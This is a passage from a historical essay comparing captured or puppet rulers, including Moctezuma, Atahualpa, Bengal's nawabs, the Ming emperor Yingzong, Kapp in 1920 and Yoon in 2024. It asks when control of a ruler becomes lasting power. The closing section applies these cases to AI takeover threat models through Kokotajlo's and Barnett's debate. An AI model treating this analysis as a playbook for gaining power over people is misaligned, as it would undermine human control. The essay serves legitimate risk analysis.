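Cortés made his most impressive use of Moctezuma's authority against a rebel, Cacama, who ruled Texcoco, a large city across the lake with perhaps 30,000 households. After the Spanish seized Moctezuma, Cacama stopped obeying both him and Cortés, and told them that if they wanted anything from him they could come and see what he was. Moctezuma advised against war because Cacama was strong and many people would die. Instead, Moctezuma used men in Cacama's circle whom he was already paying. They invited Cacama to a council in a lakeside palace, seized him and took him by boat to Cortés, who chained him up and installed a relative as ruler.

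Cortés could hardly have replaced Texcoco's ruler by force with a few hundred men. He reported that Texcoco obeyed its new ruler, who in turn obeyed Cortés. But the new ruler's control lasted about as long as the authority behind him. In a chapter that Fitch (2004) reproduces, Díaz recalled that when the army passed through Texcoco six months later, in June 1520, it got bad food, given with bad grace, and found no chiefs to deal with.

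Texcoco eventually became important to the Spanish side. Cañizares-Esguerra, reviewing Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, describes how the city's elite families realigned with Tlaxcala in the final war. By then the Spaniards had been expelled from Tenochtitlan and had no puppet there or in Texcoco. Cacama's removal may have widened a split among those families, and if so, Moctezuma's captivity helped cause the realignment. But the families chose their side when the Mexica were losing ground and Moctezuma could no longer give them orders.

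### A claim that was good only in Spain

Shortly after Cacama's arrest, Moctezuma assembled the lords of the surrounding cities and told them to obey the Spanish king. Cortés wrote that everyone wept, and a notary recorded their promises. The promises had no force in Mexico by the following summer, but Cortés could still use them in Spain to describe the Mexica as subjects who had revolted, and his siege as the recovery of a province that already belonged to the king. Eulalia Guzmán, a Mexican archaeologist whose work Molina Villeta reviews, thought Cortés had invented the whole transfer of power to obtain this legal title.

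Moctezuma's descendants also invoked his transfer of power to the Spanish crown, whether real or invented. In 1586 three of his great-grandchildren asked the crown for a thousand ducats a year each, on the ground that he had handed over his sceptre and died in the king's service. The claim remained useful generations after his captivity because the Spanish officials who honoured it had no stake in whether the Mexica had ever agreed. It did nothing to win the war, though it probably helped Cortés keep the credit for the victory.

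### Narváez's soldiers and the new allies

Cortés's largest gain in Spanish soldiers came while he held Moctezuma, but he got them by defeating Narváez's Spanish force on the coast. He had about 250 men against Narváez's 800 foot soldiers and 80 horsemen. He entered Narváez's camp after midnight, took its guns and set fire to the tower where Narváez was holding out. Cortés lost two men. The defeated soldiers promised to obey him, and he was soon leading 70 horsemen and 500 foot soldiers back to the capital.

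Moctezuma contributed to this at most indirectly. Cortés had made sure to mention the gold and jewels he was holding when he wrote to the newcomers, which may have helped him recruit them. But Moctezuma was dealing with Narváez at the same time. One of his governors gave Narváez gold in Moctezuma's name, and Narváez promised to set Moctezuma free. Cortés's control over Moctezuma was rather loose if his captive could still negotiate with his enemies.

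Many of these new soldiers soon died. According to one textbook account collected in Fitch (2004), the Spanish lost half their force and 4,000 Indigenous allies in the fighting of 1520. Reinforcements later arrived from Cuba, and thousands more Indigenous warriors joined for the siege. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had left and killed many of its defenders, although historians disagree about how much disease contributed to the conquest.

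The following table sorts the main gains by date.

| Gain | When | How the Spaniards obtained it | After the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base at Vera Cruz | Before | They founded it | Kept |
| Totonac allies | Before | Shared hostility to Moctezuma | Kept, after a brief defection to Narváez |
| Tlaxcalan alliance | Before | War, then shared hostility to Moctezuma | Kept |
| Marina's services as interpreter | Before | She joined them on the coast | Kept |
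| Gold and treasure | During | Moctezuma's orders | Mostly lost |
| Knowledge of mines and harbours | During | Moctezuma's guides and painters | Kept in memory, but of little use in the war |
| Control of Texcoco | During | Moctezuma's plot against Cacama | Already lost |
| The lords' submission | During | Moctezuma's speech | Void in Mexico, useful in Spain |
| Four ships on the lake | During | They built them in the capital | The Mexica had burned them |
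| Narváez's soldiers | During | Victory over a rival | Heavy losses |
| Texcocan allies | After | Realignment among Texcoco's elite | Not yet acquired |
| Reinforcements from Cuba | After | New arrivals by sea | Not yet acquired |
| New fleet for the siege | After | They built it | Not yet acquired |

Cortés built the four ships as soon as he entered the city, because he had noticed that the Mexica could trap him by removing the bridges in the causeways. The ships were big enough to ferry 300 men and the horses ashore. The Mexica burned them during the rising, but by then the Spaniards knew the lake, and they attacked with a fleet when they returned.

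Months of living in Tenochtitlan had also taught the Spaniards where the causeways ran, how wide the gaps were and how fresh water reached the city. That knowledge was probably the captivity's most valuable contribution to the siege. How much of it required a captive is unclear, since any observant guest could have counted the bridges. But if the Spaniards would have had to leave after a week without a hostage, the captivity gave them time to learn these things.

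### How the authority drained away

In the Florentine Codex, the Spaniards seize Moctezuma on the day they arrive and terrify the city by firing their guns. The next morning he orders food, water and fodder for them. When he summons the nobles, "they would no longer obey him, but grew angry", and they stop attending on him, but the supplies still come. People evidently kept doing what took little effort, or what seemed to protect him, after they had stopped treating him as their ruler.

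Cortés's version has no such early break, but it contains warnings, the clearest of which was Cacama's rebellion. Another came when Cortés threw the principal idols down the steps of the great temple and replaced them with Christian images. Moctezuma protested that the people would rise if they heard of it, because they believed the gods fed them. He was telling Cortés that there were orders he could not make people accept.

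Indigenous informants later told Cortés that, after Narváez landed, the Mexica expected the two Spanish armies to wear each other down, and decided to destroy the garrison in the meantime and attack the armies' survivors afterwards. This explanation suited Cortés because it leaves out Alvarado's massacre. Juan Cano, who married Moctezuma's daughter Isabel and disliked Cortés, blamed the massacre for the uprising. Both accounts could be true if the massacre turned a plan or a hope into a general uprising.

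By June the change was obvious. Cortés wrote that none of Moctezuma's subjects came out to greet him on the road back, as they always had before. Díaz added that Cortés had boasted to Narváez's captains about the respect he enjoyed in the country, then found the markets closed and the capital in revolt. Moctezuma sent a message that he regretted what had happened and would carry out Cortés's orders as usual, but by then he could offer very little. Most Spanish writers agree that the Spaniards brought him out to calm the crowd and that someone in it fatally wounded him with a stone. Several Indigenous and mestizo writers accused the Spaniards of killing him.

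The Mexica replaced Moctezuma as ruler with his brother Cuitláhuac, the lord of Iztapalapa. Once they had a ruler of their own choosing, holding Moctezuma would have been useless to the Spaniards even if he had lived.

### Whether Moctezuma was a puppet at all

All of this assumes that Cortés controlled Moctezuma, which several historians doubt. In 1944 Henry Wagner pointed out that the games and confidences in the Spanish accounts do not look much like imprisonment. Cortés himself wrote that Moctezuma often went on outings a league or two from his quarters with five or six Spaniards and at least 3,000 of his own people, who could presumably have freed him in minutes. Cortés also claimed that he offered Moctezuma his liberty several times, and that Moctezuma declined partly because captivity let him refuse his lords' demands by saying he was not free.

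Restall goes furthest, arguing, in Cañizares-Esguerra's summary, that Moctezuma was not a puppet. He collected animals, plants and unusual people, and he drew the Spaniards into his capital to add them to the collection and display his power. In this account, Cortés was a mediocre commander who followed the lead of his fellow captains and of the Tlaxcalans, who chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre of Cholula's lords along the way. The final war was a struggle among cities of the Nahua, the speakers of the Mexica language, and the Spaniards were one party to it. A reviewer in Letras Libres (2019) also rejects the old picture of a handful of men brilliantly defeating hundreds of thousands.

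Restall's account of the war fits the sorting above very well, but his account of the captivity is harder to accept in full. Molina Villeta calls it as simplistic as the legend it replaces, and some evidence from Cortés's enemies counts against it. In June 1521 Velázquez accused Cortés of imprisoning and isolating Moctezuma to steal his gold, and the official inquiry into Cortés's conduct in 1529 made a similar charge. People who wanted to ruin Cortés could have said he lied about holding Moctezuma, but they accused him of holding Moctezuma unjustly. Cortés replied in 1534 that Moctezuma had moved in willingly, but he conceded that there had been a disguised guard.

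Francis Brooks took a middle position in a 1995 article, which Molina Villeta quotes and summarises. Brooks found it unbelievable that Cortés could have captured an emperor in November 1519 without immediately telling the king. He accepted that Cortés may well have arrested Moctezuma in April 1520, when Narváez arrived and the Spaniards suddenly had much more to fear. José Luis Martínez also thought the arrest probably came after months of living together, because an arrest in the first week would have been madness.

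Cortés told the king that he had not written sooner because he had no ships. That was true, since he had stranded them himself, but his men quickly built four ships on a lake and could perhaps have built one on the coast. His silence therefore counts against him but does not settle the matter. The Mexica sources do little to support Brooks on the date, because the Florentine Codex puts the seizure on the first day.

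Molina Villeta prefers to call the arrangement a pact. He thinks Moctezuma could have killed the Spaniards but knew that thousands more would follow, and judged Cortés easier to live with than whoever came next. He relies partly on petitions from Moctezuma's family, which mention his hospitality and loyalty and mostly leave out any arrest. But the petitioners were asking the Spanish crown for money, which gave them a strong reason to present him as a willing servant of the king. It is still plausible that Moctezuma had his own reasons to cooperate, though he could have had them and still been under guard.

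### What the case supports under each reading

If Cortés was telling the truth, he controlled Moctezuma for about six and a half months. He used Moctezuma's authority to obtain treasure, maps, a farm, a legal title and a change of ruler in Texcoco. By July 1520 he had lost nearly everything that stayed within reach of the Mexica, but he kept the knowledge and the legal claim. The allies who saved him in Tlaxcala would have been there even if he had never held Moctezuma.

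Brooks's date makes the captivity look even less productive. Most of the gold and the reports about mines and harbours would have come from Moctezuma while he was still free, whether out of generosity, caution or a wish to learn what the Spaniards wanted. The Spaniards would have held him for only weeks, during which they took Narváez's army by force and lost control of the capital.

If Restall is right, the Spaniards never controlled Moctezuma's authority, so the case is not evidence for or against the idea that holding such authority briefly is enough to build independent power. It is instead an example of outsiders profiting from other people's wars. If Moctezuma helped the Spaniards under a pact, as Molina Villeta has it, he could give them far more than a frightened ruler could, but his help still ended when his own people stopped obeying him.

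The strongest remaining argument that holding Moctezuma helped the Spanish is that it weakened the Mexica. By July 1520 Moctezuma was dead, Cacama had lost Texcoco, and Alvarado had killed many of the city's warriors at the temple. These losses could have made the city easier to take a year later, but they also left the Mexica with rulers who were determined to fight. Cortés had entered the capital as a guest, with his army intact and powerful allies outside. When he fled, he had lost perhaps half of his men, and he owed his survival to those allies. It is impossible to know whether he would have done better to stay in Tlaxcala and recruit, but Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca ruler in Peru allows a comparison.

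## Captured rulers in Peru, Bengal and elsewhere: when control became lasting power

Pizarro captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, in November 1532. The Mexica had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan twelve years earlier, but no Inca army ever drove the Spaniards out of Peru. In Bengal, the English East India Company, a trading company with its own troops, began ruling through a puppet in 1757 and stayed for a century. These are probably the best historical cases for the claim that control of a ruler can become power that no longer depends on him. But both conquests took years, and both captors went through several puppets.

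### Atahualpa's eight months in captivity

Pizarro had 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback, when he reached Cajamarca, a town in the northern highlands. The Incas were just finishing a civil war in which Atahualpa's generals had captured his brother Huascar, the ruler in Cuzco. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa planned to lure the Spaniards into a trap, take their horses and best men for his army, and kill the rest.

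*Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, by Xeres, Astete and colleagues, contains eyewitness accounts, the longest by Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xeres. Pizarro set his own trap first, hiding his men in the buildings around the main square on 16 November until Atahualpa entered on a litter. In about half an hour the Spaniards killed some 2,000 of Atahualpa's people there and on the plain outside. Pizarro wanted him alive, and was slightly wounded in the hand while protecting him from the other Spaniards.

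Pizarro's most urgent gain was safety. Some of his men thought the Inca army outside the town numbered more than 40,000, yet it scattered without attempting a rescue. Kokotajlo guesses that the unfamiliar weapons frightened the soldiers and that they did not want to risk Atahualpa's life. Chiefs, some of whom ruled 30,000 people, still visited Atahualpa and kissed his hands and feet. When Pizarro asked him about rumours that troops were gathering nearby, Atahualpa answered that nobody in the country would move without his permission, so if soldiers came, Pizarro would know that Atahualpa had sent for them. No army attacked Cajamarca while he was alive.

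Atahualpa feared that the Spaniards would kill him. He offered to fill a room 22 feet long and 17 feet wide with gold, up to a line one and a half times the height of a man, and then to fill it twice with silver. He said this would take two months. People obeyed his orders, and relay runners could carry them to Cuzco in five days, but a porter loaded with treasure needed forty days for the same journey. The Spaniards did not start melting down the treasure until May 1533.

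Sancho, in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (translated in 1917), put the total at just over 1.32 million pesos of refined gold and 50,000 marks of silver, or roughly six tonnes of gold and more than eleven of silver. That is about eight times as much gold as Cortés reported melting down in Mexico.

Pizarro quickly sent a large part of his gold out of the country, whereas Cortés had left his in Moctezuma's city and lost most of it. Pizarro's brother Hernando left for Spain with 100,000 pesos and 5,000 marks for the king while Atahualpa was still a prisoner. Pizarro also promised gold to pay the ships that had brought him reinforcements, and he let some of the older soldiers go home. Sancho, who was also Pizarro's secretary, explains that Pizarro hoped these men would speak well of the country and attract settlers, because there were far too few Spaniards to hold it. Pizarro was already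 using the ransom to get men and ships, which he would still need after Atahualpa was gone.

### Scouts and reinforcements

Atahualpa's authority also protected Spaniards who left the camp. On 5 January 1533 Hernando Pizarro set out with twenty horsemen and a few men with firearms. He went to Huamachuco to check a rumour of enemy soldiers, then to the temple of Pachacamac, on the coast near present-day Lima, to collect its gold. Villagers along the way gave his party food, lodging and porters. He returned on 25 April with 27 loads of gold and 2,000 marks of silver.

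Hernando also brought Chalcuchima, one of the generals who had won the civil war for Atahualpa, to Cajamarca. In January, informants had warned Hernando that Chalcuchima was approaching with 20,000 men to free Atahualpa. Instead, the general went with Hernando's small party, and Pizarro kept him prisoner too.

Three more Spaniards left for Cuzco in February with one of Atahualpa's brothers. They had orders to do only what he wished, since otherwise people might kill them. One of them had authority to claim the city for the Spanish king in front of a notary. The claim meant little to the city's residents, but the Spaniards now had men who had seen the capital and the road to it. That knowledge was more useful than what Cortés's scouts had learned about distant gold mines, because Pizarro marched on Cuzco later that year.

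Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had meanwhile arrived on the coast. Xeres and colleagues count six ships, which brought 150 Spaniards and 84 horses. Almagro reached Cajamarca in mid-April 1533 with some of these men. They had sailed without knowing that Pizarro had captured anyone, so Atahualpa's authority did not produce the reinforcements, but his captivity gave Pizarro five months to wait for them without having to fight.

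Pizarro did not control everything Atahualpa did as his prisoner. Huascar's captors killed him while taking him to Cajamarca, and Atahualpa said they had acted without his knowledge. Clements Markham, who edited and translated the reports, cites later chroniclers who say that Huascar met two Spanish officers on the road and offered twice as much gold as his brother if Pizarro would judge between them. According to them, Atahualpa had Huascar killed when he heard about the offer. If that is true, Atahualpa used his remaining authority to get rid of the man most likely to replace him.

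Once the Spaniards had melted down most of the treasure, Pizarro had a notary declare that Atahualpa had no further ransom to pay. But he refused to release Atahualpa until more Spaniards arrived, and then, in late July 1533, had him strangled on a charge of secretly summoning an army from Quito, his northern stronghold. Sancho presents the plot as proven. But Philip Ainsworth Means, who translated his account, warns that Sancho wrote to restore Pizarro to the king's favour, and Macmillan calls the charges trumped-up.

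### After Atahualpa's death

Atahualpa's death quickly made travel harder for the Spaniards. Armies from Quito, which had fought for him in the civil war, burned bridges and food stores along the road to Cuzco. They burned half of Jauja, a city on the way, before Pizarro got there. He left 80 men at Jauja and continued with 130. On a steep slope near Cuzco, the Quito forces killed five Spaniards in one afternoon and wounded 18 horses.

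Pizarro tried to keep using Inca authority through other people. Before leaving Cajamarca, he gathered the chiefs and presented Túpac Huallpa, one of Atahualpa's brothers, as the new ruler. They said they would obey him or anyone else Pizarro gave them, but Túpac Huallpa died at Jauja within a few months. Pizarro also asked Chalcuchima to persuade the Quito commanders to lay down their arms. Chalcuchima asked him to remove his chain because "seeing me with it, no one wishes to obey me". Pizarro took it off and put him under guard instead, but the fighting continued, and Pizarro eventually had Chalcuchima burned alive for encouraging it.

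The people who had lost the civil war were more useful. At Jauja the residents came out to welcome the Spaniards, and later pointed out Quito soldiers hiding in the city. Sancho had good reason to describe Pizarro as a liberator, but people whose city was still burning would plausibly help anyone who fought the army responsible. Peoples the Incas had conquered fairly recently, such as the Cañari and the Chachapoya, also fought beside the Spaniards.

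Manco, a half-brother of both Atahualpa and Huascar, had been hiding from the Quito forces. He came to Pizarro the day before the Spaniards entered Cuzco on 15 November 1533. Pizarro made him ruler almost at once, partly to keep the assembled lords from going home or joining the other side. In four days Manco raised more than 5,000 warriors, who marched with 50 Spanish horsemen against the Quito army.

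At this stage Manco was more an ally than a puppet. He and Pizarro both wanted the northern army gone, so Pizarro did not need to force or deceive him. The Tlaxcalans' decision to join Cortés suggests that many of Pizarro's Andean allies would have joined him even if he had never captured Atahualpa. But Pizarro would first have had to survive an encounter with Atahualpa's army, and with 168 men he probably could not have.

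### Manco's rebellion

Manco remained the Spaniards' puppet ruler for about two and a half years, while they turned Cuzco into a Spanish town, founded Lima on the coast and divided much of the population among themselves as forced labour. They also demanded more and more from Manco. According to the usual account, Pizarro's brothers chained him up to extract gold, and one of them took his wife. In the spring of 1536 he persuaded Hernando Pizarro to let him leave the city to fetch a golden statue, and he came back with an army.

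The siege of Cuzco began on 6 May 1536 and lasted ten months. For the first time, most of the authority the Spaniards had been borrowing was used against them. Hernando had fewer than 200 Spaniards and a larger number of Andean allies in the city. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, as Kokotajlo recounts, but could not take the city, and his followers gradually lost heart. Another Inca army failed to take Lima. Manco withdrew to the mountains, where he and his sons kept a small independent state until 1572.

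By then the Spaniards did not need Manco. They held a port that could receive ships from Panama and Mexico, and they had allies who feared what he would do to them if he won. They also crowned another brother, Paullu, in his place.

If Manco had rebelled in December 1533, the Spaniards would have had only a few hundred men scattered across the mountains, and Lima would not yet have existed. They might have escaped with their gold, but they could hardly have kept Peru. Atahualpa's eight months of captivity gave them wealth they could keep immediately, but they needed another three years and another Inca's cooperation before their position could survive a revolt.

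### Bengal, 1757–1765

The East India Company took even longer in Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the Mughal empire. Its ruler, the nawab, governed in the emperor's name but was independent in practice. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company sent ships and troops from Madras, its base in southern India, and retook Calcutta in January 1757.

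Robert Clive, who commanded those troops, then made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,100 men against about 50,000, but Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators kept most of the nawab's army out of the fighting. Fewer than 30 of the Company's men died, and Mir Jafar became nawab within days.

In return, he had promised the Company 10 million rupees and the inhabitants of Calcutta 7.7 million for their losses, with further large presents for the army, the navy and individual officials. Clive personally received more than £200,000. The nawab's treasury did not hold enough to pay everyone, so the recipients agreed to take half at once and the rest over three years. More than a hundred boats soon carried silver down the river to Calcutta, where the Company had its own fort and ships.

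Mir Jafar also gave the Company a landlord's rights over about 880 square miles south of Calcutta. These rights were less secure than the silver, because a hostile nawab could cancel them and send his own collectors. If the Company had lost its influence over him in 1758, it would still have been richer and better armed than before Plassey, but would not have controlled Bengal.

The unpaid debt gave the Company a reason to stay involved. Mir Jafar fell behind with the payments, struggled to pay his own soldiers, and was suspected of encouraging the Dutch to send troops as a counterweight. In October 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim ceded the districts of Burdwan, Midnapore and Chittagong, whose revenue was to pay for the Company's troops. This regular income was worth more to the Company than another single payment.

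### A puppet who built his own army

Mir Qasim also used his time in office well. He moved his capital to Munger, much farther from Calcutta, hired officers who could train his soldiers in European methods, and began making muskets and cannon. Then he quarrelled with the Company over trade. Its employees traded privately on a large scale and claimed exemption from the internal duties that Indian merchants had to pay. When Mir Qasim could not make the employees pay, he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed the employees' advantage over Indian merchants.

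War broke out in June 1763. The Company restored Mir Jafar as nawab and drove Mir Qasim out of Bengal. Mir Qasim returned in alliance with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The Company's army beat their combined forces at Buxar on 22 October 1764.

Mir Jafar died in February 1765, and the Company accepted his teenage son as nawab on terms that left him little power. In August the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive told the Company's directors to expect a net gain of about £1.65 million a year.

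The grant came a little more than eight years after Plassey. By then the Company had acted through three rulers, Mir Jafar (twice), Mir Qasim and Mir Jafar's son, and had fought another war. Each stage helped pay for the next. The silver of 1757 strengthened Calcutta, the three districts paid for soldiers, and those soldiers won the war that led to the grant. But the sequence could have ended at Buxar, where the Company was again badly outnumbered.

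The Company still depended on local authority after 1765. It left most revenue collection to the nawab's officials until 1772, because few of its employees knew how to assess the land or whom to ask for payment. A terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769–70 and the Company nearly went bankrupt soon afterwards, so the revenue was disappointing, but no Indian ruler was able to take it back.

Mir Qasim went to war with the Company after about two years and eight months in office, and Manco rebelled after about two and a half years. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but in both the captor needed a ruler capable enough to raise troops and collect money, and the ruler used those abilities against the captor. A feeble puppet like Mir Jafar was safer but produced less. The longer a captor takes to turn control of a capable puppet into lasting power, the more time the puppet has to prepare.

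### The emperor whom the Ming court replaced

Esen Taishi, the leader of the Oirat Mongols, captured a ruler even more powerful than Atahualpa but gained very little from it. On 1 September 1449 he destroyed a Chinese army at Tumu, northwest of Beijing, and took the Ming emperor Yingzong prisoner.

Esen tried to use Yingzong straight away, bringing him to the walls of the frontier cities of Xuanfu and Datong. Their commanders would not open the gates, though Datong sent out some silver. The commanders still respected the emperor, but they could see that he was Esen's captive, and obeying him would have meant surrendering their cities.

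In Beijing, Yingzong's younger brother was already in charge of the government. The court made him emperor on 22 September, three weeks after the capture, and gave Yingzong the honorary title of emperor emeritus. Officials could now refuse to obey Yingzong without being disloyal to the dynasty. When Esen attacked Beijing in October, the minister of war, Yu Qian, organised a successful defence. Esen released Yingzong in 1450 and resumed trade with China.

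Esen had a strong army and a homeland that the Ming could not easily attack, so he could keep whatever he took, but he could not make people hand over much. In Peru, Huascar might have replaced the captive Atahualpa, as Yingzong's brother had replaced Yingzong, but Atahualpa's own generals held Huascar prisoner and killed him.

The captive emperor's title was still useful, though, to people whom Chinese officials were willing to accept. His brother kept him under house arrest after his return, but in February 1457 a group of officers and officials put him back on the throne in a palace coup. They could use him because they were already inside the capital and his brother was seriously ill.

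### Berlin, 1920

The leaders of the Kapp Putsch had soldiers but did not capture Germany's elected president. On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The president and most of his ministers had left during the night. They went to Dresden and then Stuttgart, where they could publicly declare Kapp's government illegal.

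Many senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. The Reichsbank, the central bank, would not release money without an authorised signature. A general strike stopped trains and factories and cut off much of Berlin's water and power. Kapp gave up on 17 March, the fifth day of the attempt, and his military partner, General Walther von Lüttwitz, soon did the same.

Kapp's failure shows that holding government buildings achieves little without the people who make orders valid. It is not quite evidence against ruling through a puppet, because Kapp did not have one. A captured finance minister could have provided the signature that the bank wanted, but he might not have helped for long, since the president was free and could have dismissed him.

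Kapp kept no power and fled to Sweden. But in Bavaria, conservatives used the crisis to force out a government led by Social Democrats, and they stayed in power after the putsch failed. They already had support in the Bavarian army and administration and did not depend on Kapp's claim to be chancellor.

### Seoul, 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Nobody was controlling him, so his orders had at least as much authority as a puppet president's would have had.

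Soldiers and police went to the National Assembly, but many were slow or reluctant to use force. Staff barricaded the doors, some members climbed over the fence, and at about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required the president to comply, and he did so at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after announcing martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

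Yoon failed with a public, drastic order that many people immediately thought illegal. A captor who used a president to approve ordinary payments would not provoke soldiers and legislators in the same way. The case is therefore good evidence that people will not obey every order an official signs, but weaker evidence about how long quieter orders might go unnoticed.

### Comparing the cases

The table includes Moctezuma and counts Mir Jafar's second reign together with the first months of his son's.

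| Ruler or claimant | Length of control | What the captor or claimant kept | Could people turn to another authority? | Did subordinates obey? | Forces or base out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moctezuma, 1519–20 | At most 6½ months | Knowledge and a legal claim | Yes, his brother | At first | Yes, allies in Tlaxcala |
| Atahualpa, 1532–33 | 8 months | Treasure and knowledge of the country | No, Huascar was dead | Yes | Yes, ships and a small coastal town |
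| Manco Inca, 1533–36 | About 2½ years | Cuzco, Lima and many allies | The Spaniards chose his replacement | Yes, until he rebelled | Yes, including Lima |
| Mir Jafar, 1757–60 | 3¼ years | Silver and land near Calcutta | The Company chose his replacement | Mostly | Yes, Calcutta, Madras and a fleet |
| Mir Qasim, 1760–63 | 2⅔ years | Three districts | The Company chose his replacement | Yes, until he rebelled | Yes |
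| Mir Jafar and his son, 1763–65 | About 2 years | The revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | No one the Company had not defeated | Mostly | Yes |
| Yingzong, 1449–50 | About a year | Some silver and plunder | Yes, his brother | Rarely | Yes, Mongolia |
| Kapp, 1920 | 5 days | Nothing | Yes, the elected government | Mostly not | No |
| Yoon, 2024 | 6 hours | Nothing | Yes, the National Assembly | Partly | No |

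The captors did best where nobody else could appoint a new ruler. The Ming court, the Mexica and the South Korean Assembly all had some accepted way to overrule or replace the person giving the orders. In Peru and Bengal the captors made the appointments themselves, so they could lose a puppet and still control the office. The Incas' civil war had helped Pizarro by killing or dividing the likely candidates.

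Obedience also mattered but was not enough. People obeyed the captive Moctezuma for months, but most of what Cortés gained from this was still in Tenochtitlan when the city rose against him. Obedience determined how much a captor could get, but how much he kept depended more on whether he had somewhere safe to put it and soldiers who did not take orders from the puppet. Every captor who kept a lot had both before he controlled anyone. Pizarro had come by ship with his own men, and Clive had troops and a fleet from Madras.

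These conditions are hard to separate. The Company could choose the next nawab largely because its army had beaten the alternatives, and its army grew because each nawab paid for it. An outside base did not guarantee success, since Esen had one and still failed. But no captor in these cases started without forces of his own and used a ruler's authority to create them.

Macmillan suggests that a state's organisation also matters. The Aztec and Inca empires were well organised and centred on cities, so they were easier to take over whole than the fragmented Maya, some of whom stayed independent until the end of the seventeenth century. Atahualpa could have gold sent from Cuzco because he had roads, runners and officials to carry out his orders, while no single ruler could command all the Maya. But the Maya also had difficult terrain and much less gold to attract invaders, so we cannot tell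 how much their lack of a central ruler protected them. An excellent administration can also work against a captor, as it did in Ming China, where officials used it to replace the captured emperor.

Kokotajlo puts more weight on the conquerors' cunning and thinks they had the advantage of experience. Pizarro presumably knew what Cortés had done in Mexico. That may explain why he captured Atahualpa on the day they met and why he was in less danger of losing the treasure, but not why so many people in Peru wanted to fight Atahualpa's generals.

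The cases also differ in how soon the captors faced a serious challenge. Manco besieged Cuzco three and a half years after the Spaniards captured Atahualpa, and Mir Qasim went to war with the Company six years after Plassey. Cortés faced an uprising after less than seven months and had to retake the city from outside.

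## What the historical cases can and cannot show about an AI

An analogy between a captive emperor and a captured minister works only if the two cases share whatever produced the result. The question here is whether a short period of control over a ruler leaves the captor with lasting power. A small conquistador army's victory over a large empire is evidence on that question only if the ruler's obedience helped the army win.

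### Kokotajlo's case for small forces

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay to challenge the idea that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. He added Afonso de Albuquerque to the cases of Cortés and Pizarro. Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region and quarrels internally. It needs better technology and cunning than its victims, but not much better. He thought this made takeover by a small AI less implausible, but accepted that it proved nothing about AI.

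One thought experiment, meant to show that equipment alone was not enough, imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. Its author doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, and attributed the difference to strategy and diplomacy. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), a short talk by Kokotajlo, calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight.

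That is a good description of how Cortés dealt with Tlaxcala. But under that description, a captive ruler is one of several sources of obedience, and Kokotajlo did not try to estimate how much of the result was due to the captive. In his telling, Afonso had no captive emperor and won by assaulting ports from the sea. If a small force can win without a puppet, we can't tell from the victories of small forces that had one how much the puppet contributed.

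### Barnett's objection about disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Around 1526 an epidemic, which he took to be smallpox, killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, he wrote, smallpox wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. He added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to treat malaria, although many African states were no better armed than the Incas. If Barnett is right, the conquests mainly show the danger of engineered pandemics.

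Kokotajlo replied that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Barnett thought such an empire would lose far more than 90% of its power, because it could no longer organise the survivors. Kokotajlo believed the early losses were closer to half. He also pointed out that smallpox reached the Mexica only after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala, and that Afonso had no help from disease at all. He added a caveat to his essay limiting its conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

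He published some of his expectations, with probabilities, in *predictions questions about conquistadors* before he finished one of those books, a 1,400-page nineteenth-century account of both conquests. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a one in ten chance of winning without the disease. He did conclude this, mainly because Cortés had "ruled all Mexico" for several months before the disease arrived.

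He committed himself in advance, which was a good safeguard against hindsight, but he also graded his own answers, and one reader complained that the criteria were vague. Another warned that such an old book could not draw on many of the documents historians now have. Restall and other historians also doubt the very months of rule he relied on.

### What the exchange settles about the window

The timing of the epidemics matters more here than the number of deaths. In Mexico, smallpox cannot explain why people obeyed Moctezuma while he was a captive, because it had not yet reached the capital. It may well explain how the Spaniards came back after they had lost him. Kokotajlo argues that allies mattered more, and Cortés had won the most important of them before he met Moctezuma. Under either explanation, the captivity contributed little to the conquest.

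Before Pizarro captured Atahualpa, an epidemic killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his heir. Their relatives fought over the succession, which helped remove the people who might have replaced Atahualpa. Kokotajlo answered Barnett that civil wars and unrest are common even without an epidemic. That is true, but unrest helps a captor much less if someone can still appoint a new ruler, as the Ming court did in 1449 after its emperor was captured.

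The exchange therefore supports the modest claim that a captor can win obedience from a society that disease has not yet weakened. Neither man asked how long the captor must hold the ruler, or what the captor still has after losing him.

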